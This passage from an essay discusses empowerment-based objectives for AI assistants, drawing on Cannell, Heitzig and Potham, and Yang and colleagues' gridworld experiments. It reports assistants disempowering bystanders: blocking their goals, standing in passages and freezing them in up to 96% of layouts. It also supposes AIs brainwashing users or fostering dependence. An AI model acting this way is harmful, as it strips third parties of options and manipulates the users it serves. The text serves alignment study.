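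One reader objected in the comments that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Evolution may have given people these desires because they tended to increase power, but that doesn't make power what people want. An AI whose only goal was people's power would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves. The reader also agreed with another commenter that such an AI would have people build up resources and never spend them.

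Cannell replied that, over a long enough period, maximising a person's power leads to the same plan as maximising whatever they value. He wasn't claiming that people consciously seek power. He accepted that maximising power means giving up some enjoyment in the short term. An AI could deal with this by learning what people enjoy and using that knowledge for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

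Maximising human options instead of the machine's own is a reasonable change, but the AI would still have to learn what people value. Someone who saves for 50 years and dies the next day has had plenty of options but spent little on things they enjoyed. To know when the person should stop saving, the AI has to learn what they would enjoy and how much they would give up for it. Similarly, if a patient has a constant dull ache that doesn't limit what they can do, curing it adds no options. An AI that maximised only the patient's options would have no reason to cure the ache, and it would avoid a painkiller that made the patient drowsy.

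The claim about the long term is also too strong. Turner and colleagues showed that the state with more power can be the wrong choice for most goals. The best plan for a would-be violinist soon differs from the best plan for someone who wants to keep as many careers as possible open.

The reader then asked how the formula would distinguish between spending Monday earning money to give someone on Tuesday and spending it brainwashing them into being better at getting money for the rest of their life. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could earn the money more effectively itself. That removes one motive for brainwashing, but however good the AI was at earning, the person could still spend the money, so making them want to spend less would preserve their options.

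Cannell accepts that an AI might eventually change people's minds if those minds became the main limit on human power. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that the values furthest from empowerment are the least likely to last anyway. The reader replied that those values determine what the future contains, since a civilisation full of music and friendship could be as powerful as one full of paperclips. As with Land's argument, a value's failure to last would not show that it was worthless.

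### When helping one person harms another

An AI that empowers its user can also take options away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager. This gives the manager more flexibility but makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The researchers call this *bystander disempowerment*, a loss of influence for someone the assistant was not asked to help. Many assistants doing this could contribute to gradual disempowerment across society.

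To measure the loss, they compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same setting:

D = J(reference) − J(trained).

J is the bystander's empowerment added up over the episode, with later steps counting for less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about moves that help the user but harm the bystander. If the trained assistant makes these moves more often than the reference assistant, and the extra losses outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less influence. For example, if 20 extra moves each take half a bit of influence from the bystander and everything else adds at most 6 bits, the bystander loses at least 4 bits overall. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic. It explains how the harm adds up, but only experiments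 can show how often it happens.

The experiments used five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goal, which moved to a new square whenever they reached it. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead. The other inferred the user's goal and helped them to reach it. Neither got any reward for helping or sparing the bystander. For each level of ability, Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander lost influence:

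| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates are for the test grids and aren't estimates for offices or hospitals. The layout generator was designed to start the user where boxes could trap them, so that the assistant had something to fix.

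The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Some that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner blocked by a box. A human helper might have moved the box out of courtesy, but the assistant never did, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

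Greater ability did not always make things worse. The rate fell from 56% to 31% when an empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to pick one that hurt the bystander. It also no longer had a body on the grid, so it couldn't stand in anyone's way. The rate hardly changed for the goal-inferring assistant.

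The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two types of assistant. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress, which freezing stopped. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them.

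The 27% figure may be low partly because the trained assistant was compared with one that acts at random. A random assistant would presumably freeze the bystander now and then, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. Still, both types faced the same standard, and the gap between 27% and 96% is far too large to be chance. The choice of objective made no significant difference with the two weaker kinds of assistant, but it mattered more once the assistant was capable enough to act on it.

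One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals less often, and a company may struggle to sell an assistant that serves its owner less well in order to benefit strangers.

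Maximising a plain sum of people's options, measured in bits, doesn't guarantee that everyone is protected either. Suppose a user has 16 options (4 bits) and a bystander has 4 (2 bits), for a total of 6 bits. If an assistant could give the user 128 options by trapping the bystander, leaving them only one, the total would rise to 7 bits. An assistant following Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 would not do this, because the sum it minimises would rise from 1/16 + 1/4 ≈ 0.31 to 1/128 + 1 ≈ 1.01.

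### Whose options, how far ahead, and giving them up

Any of these objectives needs a list of the people who count. Cannell would consider a wide list that might include animals and even the dead, if the AI recognised them as agents. Heitzig and Potham mention two unsolved problems, who counts as human and how to value the creation of new people, which is a question in population ethics. Under their formula, two people who each have eight options have a combined power of 2 bits. Adding a third person with eight options lowers it to about 1.4 bits, because every new person adds to the sum that the AI tries to keep small. An AI that could influence the birth rate would therefore count each birth as a loss, however good the child's prospects. The formula avoids this only if the list of people is fixed beforehand.

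The horizon is just as hard to choose. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant maximised the number of places another agent could reach. When it looked far enough ahead, it got out of the way so that the other agent could go down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel has few immediate choices. Salge and Polani note that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but ignore slow environmental damage. A very long horizon brings back the problem of endless saving. Cannell suggests matching the AI's patience to the person's, but people are patient about some things and not others, and many wish they were more patient.

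The hardest problem is that people often want to give up options, as when they marry, take vows, have children or sell the family house. A pilot who wants to land is also choosing to have fewer options for a while, and Du and colleagues' copilot sometimes prevented the landing.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this better than plain empowerment because it counts goals that the person can actually achieve. If the AI always refused to carry out an irreversible choice, the person could never achieve that goal, so their power would be lower from the start. The AI therefore has a reason to promise in advance that it will obey, and also a reason to check before acting. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's goal-achievement score is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises the score to 0.96, and a second request lowers it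 slightly because of the delay.

But that calculation assumes the robot considers only the person's power at the moment they give the order, not what they lose afterwards. Heitzig and Potham say a robot that considered the future would ask for confirmation more often. Someone entering a monastery might have to confirm the decision many times if their assistant counted every year inside as a loss.

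Letting people give up options whenever they approve isn't safe either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Some users let the model write emotionally important messages and appeared to send them word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. An AI that took approval as permission might therefore learn to make people dependent on it.

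An assistant needs some idea of what a person wants in order to tell a considered choice from a mistaken or manipulated one. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts by treating all goals equally, then gives more weight to the goals the person seems to have. With no learning, it would only preserve options, and with very fast learning, it would become an ordinary assistant that pursues its best guess at what the person wants. For example, the AI would help a graduate who seemed set on teaching to become a teacher, while keeping some other careers within reach in case she changed her mind. The designer would have to choose how quickly the AI learns and forgets, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested any settings.
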